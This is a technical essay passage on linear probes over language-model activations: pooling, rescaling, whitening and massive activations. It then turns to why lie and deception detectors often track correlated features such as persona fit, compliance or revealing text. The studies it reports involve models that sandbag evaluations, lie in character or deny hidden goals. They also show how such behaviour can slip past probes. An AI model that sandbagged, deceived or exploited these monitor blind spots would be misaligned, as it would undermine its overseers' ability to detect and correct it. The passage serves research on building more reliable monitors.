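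Some unwanted correlations remained in individual examples. The probe classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Asking for a holiday itinerary before asking how to harass people lowered the score, which looks like dilution. In a request that mentioned a "jammer", that word had a high score, but the query q gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. An attention probe can therefore fail even when v detects the intended feature, because q weights tokens by a different feature.

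### When learned attention helps

EleutherAI compared pooling rules on a wider range of classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean pooling was more accurate than last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and less accurate on another. On the first collection, attention probes with eight heads mostly outperformed mean pooling, while one-head probes had mixed results. On the second, attention probes weren't clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe by giving all its weight to the final position, but the trained probes didn't reliably benefit from this flexibility.

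These results measure only accuracy. One hint about what the probes detect is that, on a dataset of short biographies, a single-head probe attended to words related to gender. This would suggest that the probe relied on a correlated feature if it was trained to predict occupation, but it would be the intended behaviour if it was trained to predict gender. It's unclear from the post which label was used.

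Learned attention can also do worse than a plain average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention probes on its coordinates for comparing models consistently did worse than mean-pooled probes when the classes were unbalanced. The suggested reason is that an attention probe must also learn which tokens matter, and rare positives provide little training signal for this.

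A correlated feature could cause the same problem even with balanced classes. EleutherAI starts training with q = 0, where the gradient of a text's score with respect to q is the covariance of the activations across the text's tokens, multiplied by v. A feature with the same value on every token contributes nothing to this covariance, so q can't learn from it, but v can learn it immediately. If the data pair a whole-text feature such as Spanish with a one-token mark, v may therefore fit the labels through language before q has learned to weight the mark, leaving little gradient to train q further. To test this, one could train attention probes on Spanish texts with a planted string and English texts without it, then test them with the string in the English texts instead.

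## How do activation norms and rescaling change what a probe detects?

Pooling changes the lengths of the feature vectors, and so does any other rescaling of the activations. Some rescaling happens inside the network, where activations usually get longer from layer to layer. Researchers also rescale activations before training a probe.

### Scale and penalty are interchangeable

If we multiply every activation by k and divide a probe's weights w by k, its scores and loss stay the same, but its penalty falls from τ|w|² to τ|w|²/k². Multiplying all activations by k therefore has the same effect as dividing τ by k² (or, in scikit-learn, multiplying C by k²). The same holds for λ in ridge regression. Rescaling doesn't change the direction of mean-difference probes or unpenalised probes.

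Rescaling the activations can change which feature a probe follows when the correlation is imperfect. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9 and vectors of length 1 for code and 3 for language, a ridge probe with λ = 1 followed language and got every conflict text wrong. If all the activations were 4.4 times as long, λ = 1 would have the same effect as λ = 0.05 on the original activations, and the probe would be about 85% accurate on the conflict texts.

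### Norms grow with depth

A factor of 4.4 is realistic. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports how much the norm (length) of activations grows across the analysed layers of three models, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) does the same for five probed layers of three others. If everything in the activations grows at the same rate, a fixed penalty weakens by the square of each factor:

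| Model | Growth in norm | Weakening of a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| GPT-J | 3.1 times | 10 times |
| Pythia | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| Llama | 8.8 times | 77 times |

Activation norms differ even more between models. At the same probed layer, they were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama, so the same value of τ can be 400 times weaker in one model than in another.

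For a probe, the typical distance of a layer's activations from their mean is a better measure of scale than their norm. The norm also depends on the baseline b, which a fitted intercept absorbs, so lengthening b alone doesn't change the strength of the penalty. Dividing each layer's activations by this typical distance makes a fixed τ comparable across layers without changing the angles or relative lengths of the feature vectors.

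The norm grows with depth because, in most current language models, each sublayer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Probes usually read this stream. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the sum must grow with depth. If the outputs are equally long and perpendicular, the norm after n sublayers is proportional to √n, and a fixed penalty weakens in proportion to n. The Beam model divides the stream by √n to keep its norm roughly constant, so probes on it should need less adjustment. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes other designs that reduce the growth, but argues that networks use the growth as a signal of depth.

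Long activations do little harm to the network because each block normalises its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a block's output depends far more on an activation's direction than on its length. A probe trained on the raw residual stream skips this normalisation, so long activations can distort its output.

### Feature strength by layer

The 37-feature experiment also trained probes at each layer. Most features kept their rank, but a few moved a lot. Language was fairly strong in the early layers, dropped sharply, and was strongest in the last layers. Argumentative structure (whether a passage argues for a thesis) rose almost to the top in the middle layers. Code fell between the early and late layers. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI stayed near the bottom throughout, while harmfulness and refusal moved around more in the middle.

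If the noise is equal in every direction, growth in the norm alone can't explain these changes, because it multiplies every squared length by the same factor and preserves their order. In that case, the relative lengths must have changed. The author interprets this as the middle layers working with more abstract features, which fits the opposite paths of language and argumentative structure. If the noise is unequal, the changes could instead come from a fixed penalty whose effect weakens with depth. The probe would then depend less on the features' plain lengths and more on their whitened lengths, which can reorder the features even if their vectors don't change. Repeating the comparison with activations rescaled to a common size at each layer would distinguish between these explanations.

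A middle layer is therefore a safer choice for a probe when language is the likely confounder. This helps little with lie detection, because the signal for lying was weak at every layer.

### What standardisation and whitening do to the direction

Suppose we subtract the mean activation μ̄ and apply a matrix A, so that the probe sees z = A(x − μ̄). In the strong-penalty limit its weight vector points along the class-mean difference of z, which is AΔμ. Its score is (AΔμ)·A(x − μ̄), so in the original coordinates

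w ∝ AᵀAΔμ

With no preprocessing, A is the identity and w points along Δμ. Standardisation divides each coordinate by its standard deviation sⱼ, so w has coordinates Δμⱼ/sⱼ². For whitening, AᵀA is the inverse of the total covariance Σₓ, so w is Σₓ⁻¹Δμ. This has the same direction as Σ⁻¹Δμ, because Σₓ and Σ differ only by a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ.

The earlier case illustrates the effect on perfectly correlated features. Spanish has the longer vector but lies along a much noisier direction, with a = (1, 0), c = (0, 3) and Σ = diag(0.25, 9). The last column uses the same activations rotated by 45 degrees, which spreads each feature over both coordinates.

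| Preprocessing | w in the limit | Feature followed | Feature followed after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Δμ | language | language |
| Standardisation | Δμⱼ/sⱼ² | code | language |
| Whitening | Σ⁻¹Δμ | code | code |

Standardisation corrects for the noise only when the noisy direction lines up with a single coordinate. In a language model, a feature is usually spread over many coordinates, so a noisy direction that doesn't line up with any one of them is the more realistic case.

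Standardisation also can't cancel interference between overlapping features. In the example with independent features a = (1, 0) and c = (3, 3), the class-mean difference was (2, 0). Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so the second stays at zero and the standardised probe makes the same errors as the mean-difference probe. Whitening gives the error-free direction (1, −1).

Whitening also stops the ridge penalty λ from changing the probe's direction. In whitened coordinates, the within-class covariance is the identity minus a multiple of δδᵀ, where δ is the whitened class-mean difference. Adding λI to this covariance and inverting the sum gives a matrix that maps δ to a multiple of itself, so the probe has the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ in the original coordinates for every λ.

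### Scaling each activation to unit length

No single matrix A describes dividing each activation by its own norm, because the divisor changes from text to text.

If the baseline b is much longer than the feature vectors, scaling activations to unit length removes each feature's component along b and divides the rest by |b|. Let b = (10, 0), a = (0, 1) for code and c = (3, 0) for language. On the raw activations, a mean-difference probe trained on perfectly correlated features responds more to language than to code, by 9 to 1 in squared length. After scaling, the probe responds mainly to code, because language mostly changed the activation's length and switching it now barely moves the activation. If the two vectors were swapped, scaling would erase code instead. Which feature scaling removes depends on which one lies along the average activation, regardless of which one the researcher wants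 to detect.

The scaling also makes features that were exactly additive interact. Spanish activations have larger norms in this example, so the scaled vector for code has length 0.08 in Spanish and 0.14 in English.

One argument for scaling activations to unit length is that the next block normalises its input in much the same way, so the probe's input is closer to what the network itself uses. This argument is stronger when the aim is to explain the network than when it is only to detect a property of the text.

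### When a few coordinates dominate

In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values on certain tokens. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that these "massive activations" are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude in their layer. They often appear at an early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which the residual connections carry them forward. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds that they persist through later layers, in both language and vision models.

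A very large activation coordinate causes problems for a probe when it varies between texts. If it is the same for every text, it only adds a constant to the probe's score, which a fitted intercept removes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined activations at individual words in 25 models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance, which coincided with outlier coordinates. The largest value was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

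Suppose one outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 500 and is unrelated to the label. The other 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and the class means differ by 0.2 in each. Together, these 4,095 coordinates could separate the classes almost perfectly, with a Δμ of length 12.8. But with 500 texts per class, the sample means typically differ by about 32 in the outlier coordinate by chance. A mean-difference probe then points mostly along the outlier, and its AUROC on new texts is about 0.50. Standardising the coordinates first shrinks the chance difference to 0.06, less than the 0.2 in each useful coordinate, and raises the AUROC to nearly 1. A lightly penalised probe with enough data avoids the problem without standardisation.

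### When one token dominates an average

The first token of a text is the most common place for massive activations, and its influence on a mean-pooled probe depends heavily on the model. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the norm of the first token relative to other tokens in sixteen models. They also computed a statistic from mean-pooled activations on 10,000 passages, which shows how much more alike a model's layers are than they would be if each layer's update were unrelated to the others. They then repeated it after scaling every token to unit length before averaging:

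| Model | Largest first-token norm ratio | Excess similarity of layers | After scaling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 11 | −17% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 41% | 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41% | 41% |

Scaling made a large difference in the models with a dominant first token but almost none in OLMo-2. Gahtan and colleagues did not train any probes, but a probe on the same averages would receive the same distorted input.

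The ratio of 310 in Llama seems to conflict with the maximum of 30 to 40 that Li and Subramani found in a closely related model. A likely explanation is that the outlier falls on the special start token that Llama's tokenizer puts before the text, while Li and Subramani read only the activations of words.

A fixed start token has the same activation in every text, but averaging divides that activation by the number of tokens. With a norm 310 times that of an ordinary token, the start token contributes 3.1 times an ordinary token's norm to the average of a 100-token text, and 1.55 times to that of a 200-token text. Text length becomes a feature with a very long vector. If the code passages in a training set are longer than the prose, a mean-difference probe may detect length. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this, as does scaling tokens before averaging when texts are long.

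The 37-feature experiment shows no sign of such a problem, since passage length hardly predicted the winner and the ranking barely changed in Llama-3.1-8B.

New architectures won't necessarily remove the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output, and the same start-token outlier formed inside it. Pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier larger. The low ratios in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2 show that its size can vary greatly between trained models.

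### Why high-variance directions are cheap

Outliers are an extreme case of a general preference for high-variance directions, which Holstege and colleagues describe by rewriting the penalty in whitened coordinates. Let λⱼ be the variance of the activations along their j-th principal direction (not to be confused with the ridge strength λ), and let vⱼ be the change in the probe's score when an activation moves one standard deviation along it. The L2 penalty becomes

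τ Σ vⱼ²/λⱼ

For the same influence on the score, the penalty is 100 times smaller along a direction with a variance of 100 than along one with a variance of 1. Whitening the activations first changes the penalty to τ Σ vⱼ², which penalizes the same influence equally in every direction.

They measure how "simple" a probe is by its Rayleigh quotient, wᵀΣₓw/|w|², the variance of its scores divided by its squared length. A probe that relies on high-variance directions has a high quotient. In the overlapping example above, the mean-difference probe has a quotient of 10, and the whitened probe, which makes no errors, has a quotient of 0.5.

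On centred data, the variance of the scores equals the average squared margin, up to a constant. The max-margin classifier on whitened data therefore minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at least 1. This discourages margins larger than necessary, much like the losses that Puli and colleagues proposed.

### The synthetic experiment and its theorem

Holstege and colleagues tested the idea in their simulation with 1,000 examples and ρ = 0.8. One coordinate carried the intended feature with a little noise. A second carried the companion feature, with both signal and noise five times as large. A varying number of other coordinates contained only noise. In the test data, the companion agreed with the label half the time.

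Without whitening, logistic regression relied on the companion feature and memorised the exceptions, and it performed worse as the number of noise coordinates grew. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect, even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there were more noise coordinates than examples, accuracy was still far higher than without whitening.

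Their Theorem 1 covers the case with more noise coordinates than examples. If the correlation is below 1 and both numbers grow in a fixed ratio, the whitened max-margin classifier's weights on the two features converge to those that ordinary least squares would give them with unlimited data. These weights mostly favour the intended feature. Making the companion feature larger doesn't increase its influence, because its weight shrinks in proportion.

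Putting their noise level (a standard deviation of 0.1 relative to the signal) into the theorem's formulas shows how much depends on the exceptions:

| Correlation ρ | Response to intended feature | Response to companion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| approaching 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the features are correlated at ρ = 0.8, whitening lets the probe learn from the training examples where they disagree. As those examples disappear, the probe loses its preference for the intended feature, and its scores on cases where the features disagree go to zero.

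### Results on real benchmarks

The same study compared preprocessing methods on three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the companion is the background. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the companion is gender. In MultiNLI, the label is the logical relation between two sentences and the companion is the presence of negation words. Holstege and colleagues finetuned an image network or BERT on each dataset, then trained an L2-penalised logistic probe on the final layer. They chose the penalty by validation accuracy, without using companion labels.

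Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The results were similar with newer networks, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

They attribute the gains to simplicity, since the untreated probes lay along the highest-variance directions and the whitened ones along directions with much lower variance. The MultiNLI results fit this account if negation words are not a high-variance feature. The standardisation results fit it less well. Standardisation also lowered the Rayleigh quotient, though by less than whitening did. But its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 10 points below that of no preprocessing, so a lower quotient is evidently not enough to make a probe robust.

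About 5% of the Waterbirds training images break the correlation, so the data behind these gains contain some evidence about the intended feature. The networks had also been finetuned on the task, unlike the frozen language models used in most safety probing.

### What whitening can't reveal

When the correlation is perfect, no preprocessing can recover the information missing from the labels. Whitening only makes the probe's response to each feature depend on its signal-to-noise ratio, aᵀΣ⁻¹a or cᵀΣ⁻¹c, instead of its vector's length. If the companion's vector is three times as long as the target's, the whitened probe responds less to the companion only if the noise variance along the companion's vector is more than nine times as large as along the target's.

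Whitening doesn't change the probe's direction when noise is equal in every direction. This limits what one can infer from the synthetic experiment, where the companion's noise grew with its signal. If language is a larger and cleaner signal than lying, a lie detector trained on whitened activations from Spanish lies and English truths will still detect Spanish.

### Estimating the covariance from few examples

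Whitening requires an estimate of Σₓ, which is inaccurate when the sample is small. Suppose the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, and there are twice as many examples as coordinates. The sample variances along the estimated principal directions then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so whitening amplifies some directions far more than others even though their true variances are equal. When the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates, the smallest sample variances are close to zero and the amplification becomes extreme.

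With the settings above and ρ = 0.8, the formulas in Theorem 1 imply an accuracy of 99.8% on the conflict cells when there are 10% more noise coordinates than examples, but only 83% when there are 1% more. Holstege and colleagues likewise found in simulations that whitening with the plain sample covariance did badly when the two numbers were equal.

As the number of coordinates grows further, the amplification weakens. Whitening then makes the centred examples equally long and almost exactly perpendicular to each other. If the classes are balanced, every example gets the same margin, so the max-margin classifier is the whitened mean-difference probe. The strength of the penalty then no longer affects the probe's direction.

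Shrinkage is the usual remedy for unstable estimates. The simplest version adds a constant ε to every variance, which gives w ∝ (Σ + εI)⁻¹Δμ in the strong-penalty limit. This is the ridge path again, so a large ε undoes the whitening and returns the probe to Δμ. Holstege and colleagues instead use a method by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the estimated directions and adjusts each variance separately. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this method did slightly but not significantly better on average than the plain estimate. On MultiNLI, which has over 200,000 training examples, the two were nearly equivalent.

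Since the covariance requires no labels, one could also estimate it from a large collection of ordinary text. This would change the contest between features, because code and language both vary in such text and add to the variance along their own directions. If vₐ is the variance of s in that text and the vectors are perpendicular, the strength of code after whitening is

|a|²/(σ² + vₐ|a|²)

and language has the same form. With lengths of 1 and 3 and σ² = 0.1, a text collection balanced in both features gives strengths of 0.91 and 0.99, so the longer vector still wins, but only just. If only 1% of the texts are Spanish, the strength of language rises to about 20. Whitening on ordinary text therefore tames common features and amplifies rare ones, which would help a probe for a rare behaviour only if its companion were common.

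## What do lie and deception probes track in practice, and how can one find out?

Lying was among the weakest features in the 37-feature experiment, so a lie detector should often track another feature that distinguishes the lies in its training data. Consistent with this, many published detectors do well in tests but get worse when true answers lack a feature that usually accompanies truth, and some then rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

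### Lies told in character

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked whether lie detectors recognise falsehoods that a model produces while playing a role. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once under a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that gave it one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a wizard or a medieval physician. They kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a physician who recommends bleeding for a fever is lying, even though it stays in character.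 The researchers chose this definition because a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

In these data the system prompt alone reveals the label. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three test sets in which a companion feature always accompanies the false answer:

- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model assigns the false answer a higher probability in every pair.
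- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves the answer open.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]". Other items demand parentheses.

These are the two conflict cells for a probe whose training data paired truth with the companion. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, a version of the first adapted to chat, and a new probe, with true answers as the positives.

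| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
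| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

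Most of the earlier probes score well with separate prompts, but three fall below chance with a shared prompt. On the compliance test, all of them fall below chance except the one based on the question "Are you being deceptive?". That probe does better only because its developers had reversed its direction based on earlier results. With the usual sign it would score 0.044, in line with the others.

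An AUROC near 0 shows that the companion feature affects the probe's score more than truth does, but not how much more. The test questions follow a few templates, so their scores probably vary little within each class. If true answers score only 0.2 nats below false ones on average, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.05 nats, the AUROC is 0.002.

### What changes when the prompt is shared

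True and false answers under assistant and persona prompts make a grid of four cells. The original data fill only one diagonal of this grid. The control compares true with false answers under the persona prompt, and Von Klinski and colleagues also made this comparison under the assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 under the assistant prompt and 0.328 under the persona prompts. This difference is evidence against activations being a simple sum of a truth vector and a prompt vector, since a probe would then separate true from false answers equally well under either prompt.

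Such a reversal requires an interaction between truth and prompt. This interaction corresponds to whether the answer fits the prompt, because true answers fit the assistant prompt and false answers fit the persona prompt. Compliance, likelihood and agreement with the persona all vary with this fit.

We can estimate how strongly each probe responds to truth and to fit from its AUROCs under the two prompts. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC corresponds to a gap of √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations between the class means. This gap is the effect of truth plus the effect of fit under the assistant prompt, and truth minus fit under the persona prompt. Half the sum of the two gaps is therefore the effect of truth, and half the difference is the effect of fit. These estimates are rough because the AUROCs are averages over 15 personas.

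| Probe | Assistant prompt | Persona prompt | Effect of truth | Effect of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.991 | 0.328 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.881 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Replies to one prompt | 0.986 | 0.901 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| New probe | 0.978 | 0.976 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

Even the three probes that fell below chance respond to truth, but they respond more to fit.

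Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance and likelihood explain at least part of the failures under a shared prompt. The compliance test gives this little support, because its scores have a rank correlation of only about −0.2 with the scores under a shared prompt across the nine earlier rows of the table. The probe trained on replies to one prompt did worst on compliance but best of the nine under a shared prompt. Perhaps obeying a formatting rule and staying in character are different features in the activations.

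That same probe's score on the compliance test also varied between models: 0.032 in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. The ranking in the 37-feature experiment barely changed between models, but for compliance it seems unsafe to rely on a small model to find dangerous companions.

### How the new probe separates truth from compliance

The new probe is a logistic regression on the token that ends the model's turn. It is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in three equally weighted formats. In the first two, a request to state a fact is followed by a supplied reply that is true or false, and either affirmative or negated. In the third, the system prompt contains an instruction to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, for example "No matter the question, always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The label still depends on factual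 correctness, so every true answer in this format goes against the instruction.

A true statement complies with the request for a fact, so truth and compliance agree in two-thirds of the data and disagree in one-third, which gives ρ = 1/3. If their vectors are perpendicular, the earlier formula for imperfect correlation implies that even a mean-difference probe would track truth unless the compliance vector were more than √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as the truth vector. A lightly penalised probe could still track truth with a larger difference in length.

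Von Klinski and colleagues added the changes one at a time:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, read at their final token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced wrong answers added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on personas came from reading the probe at a different token, but only the forced wrong answers fixed compliance. In Gemma 4, the chat-format probe scored 0.215 under a shared prompt and the new probe scored 0.988, so the extra data can matter for personas too.

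The perfect scores on the three special tests are weak evidence of general reliability, since the training data were designed to break two of those correlations. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contain no personas. The new probe's average score over the personas was at least 0.900 in every model, with or without the shared prompt. Its lowest score for a single persona was 0.693, for the wizard in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-described fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one. They tested only single-turn conversations with personas set by a system prompt, but models can also drift into a persona over many turns.

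### When a companion changes sign between datasets

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark describe how one representation of truth can produce several different truth directions. This can happen when another feature correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. Their example is close association, as between Beijing and China, which is present both in the true statement "The city of Beijing is in China" and in the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China."

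The probability that a model gives each statement provides a rough measure. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for the statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. If close association has the same correlations and its vector c is perpendicular to the truth vector a, the class-mean differences are

2(a + 0.85c) and 2(a − 0.63c)

Their inner product is proportional to |a|² − 0.54|c|². The cosine between the two apparent truth directions therefore depends on how long the companion's vector is:

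| Length of c relative to a | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.37 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.65 |

If the correlations were 1 and −1, the inner product would be proportional to |a|² − |c|², as in the length rule. (The two truth vectors that Bürger and colleagues fitted to affirmative and negated statements are an example.)

In LLaMA-2-13B, the axes that separate true from false for these two datasets point in opposite directions in early layers, become perpendicular, and later align. One would expect this if truth gradually becomes stronger than association. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change in a probe's performance. A probe for simple affirmative facts was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated statements was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. In middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement.

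Training a probe on datasets with opposite correlations should make it rely less on the correlated feature, and Marks and Tegmark found that it does. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to training data of the form "x is larger than y" improved accuracy on datasets with quite different topics and structures.

The features correlated with truth can differ between tasks, which also makes it harder to tell whether models have a single truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of probes for correct answers on different tasks had cosines below 0.5, and that only well-aligned probes transferred. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 would be substantial agreement. Differences in the correlated features and noise in the probe estimates would lower the cosine even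 if truth had the same vector in every task.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides evidence for a shared direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the directions for affirmative statements and for truth in general are more closely aligned in more capable models. This could happen because the truth vector gets longer relative to the vectors that accompany it, but the cosines alone don't establish that.

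### Deception probes on new tasks

Correlated features are harder to identify when the probe is tested on a different task. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a logistic probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. On a third test, which asked about insider trading directly, the AUROC was 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

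The activations contained enough information to do much better. Yoo and Skapars computed the 100 principal components that explain the most variance in the role-play activations. Probes that used only these components and were trained on labelled examples from the two harder tasks reached 0.936 and 0.869.

They then looked for components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer to a target task. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on that task. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on insider-trading reports with about 15 components, and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14.

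These scores are an upper bound because the components were chosen using target labels, even though the probe's weights were learned from role-play. Such labels would not be available when monitoring for an unknown form of deception. Yoo and Skapars scored the probes on held-out target examples, which limits overfitting to individual examples but still uses knowledge of the target task. The bound is also approximate, because adding one component at a time can miss the best combination.

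To avoid using target labels, they had a language model describe each component from the role-play examples at its two extremes and rate how well the contrast would generalise. The 19 components that received the highest rating in each of two runs gave AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.662, closing 78% and 25% of the gaps to the upper bounds.

Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did not improve on the original. That probe's largest weights were therefore on components that did not transfer, as one would expect if a companion were stronger than deception in the role-play data. Dropping a component shortens every feature vector that lies partly along it, and a useful selection shortens the companion's vector more than deception's. But Yoo and Skapars did not identify a companion or measure its vector.

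A forum post, *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, reports a worse failure, in which probes trained on role-play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in five models. These are far enough below 0.5 to suggest that some feature accompanies deception in the role-play data and honesty in the sandbagging data. However, the post reports 0.157 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Yoo and Skapars found 0.606. Running both procedures on the same examples, and matching the layer, pooling and penalty one at a time, could show what causes the difference.

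### When the text gives the behaviour away

A probe can also detect words about a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing textual evidence, such as a revealing system prompt or chain of thought, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 when the textual evidence was left in, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

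Removing a companion is a milder test than reversing it. Let the intended feature have length 1 and the companion length 3, with perpendicular vectors and σ = 1, and train a mean-difference probe on data that always pair them:

| Companion in the test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Accompanies the intended feature | 1.00 |
| Same in both classes | 0.67 |
| Accompanies the opposite class | 0.00 |

A probe trained on the intended feature alone would reach 0.92, so a fall to 0.67 doesn't mean that the model lacks a better signal. Likewise, an AUROC of 0.51 on silent sandbagging shows only that this linear probe fails, and another might work. Filtering can also remove tokens where the model represents the behaviour itself, so part of the drop in performance may come from losing those tokens rather than from losing revealing words.

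*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its probes detected whether a model was denying its hidden goal with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models trained to have one. The lowest AUROC was 0.63, for a model that sandbags on mathematics. The high scores show that a probe can be useful for auditing, but a probe could also achieve them by detecting a feature that always accompanies the denials.

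*Position* (2026) applies deception probes from Apollo Research to honest text that shares surface features with deception, such as sarcasm or recitation, and finds that the probes often flag it as deceptive. Testing them on deceptive text without those features would show whether the probes respond to the features or simply have a low threshold.

### The same problem in language assessment

The same difficulty arises outside deception. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write, using activations from seven models on 6,049 texts in seven languages. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement with the levels assigned to the texts and 0 for chance agreement.

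| | Texts from the same collections | Texts from a new collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text, sentence and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On new collections, the probes lost most of their advantage over simple measures of length. Language could easily serve as a proxy for level during training, because 96% of the Italian texts were at A2 or B1, while 76% of one English collection was at B2 or above. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes learned language, topic and other properties of the collections.

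They did not test that explanation directly, and the labels themselves may contribute to the drop. Some collections use expert ratings, and one uses the level of the course that a learner attended, so even a perfect detector of proficiency would seem to make errors on a new collection. Comparing essays at different levels from the same language and exam, all scored by the same raters, would separate the two causes.

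### A procedure for checking a probe

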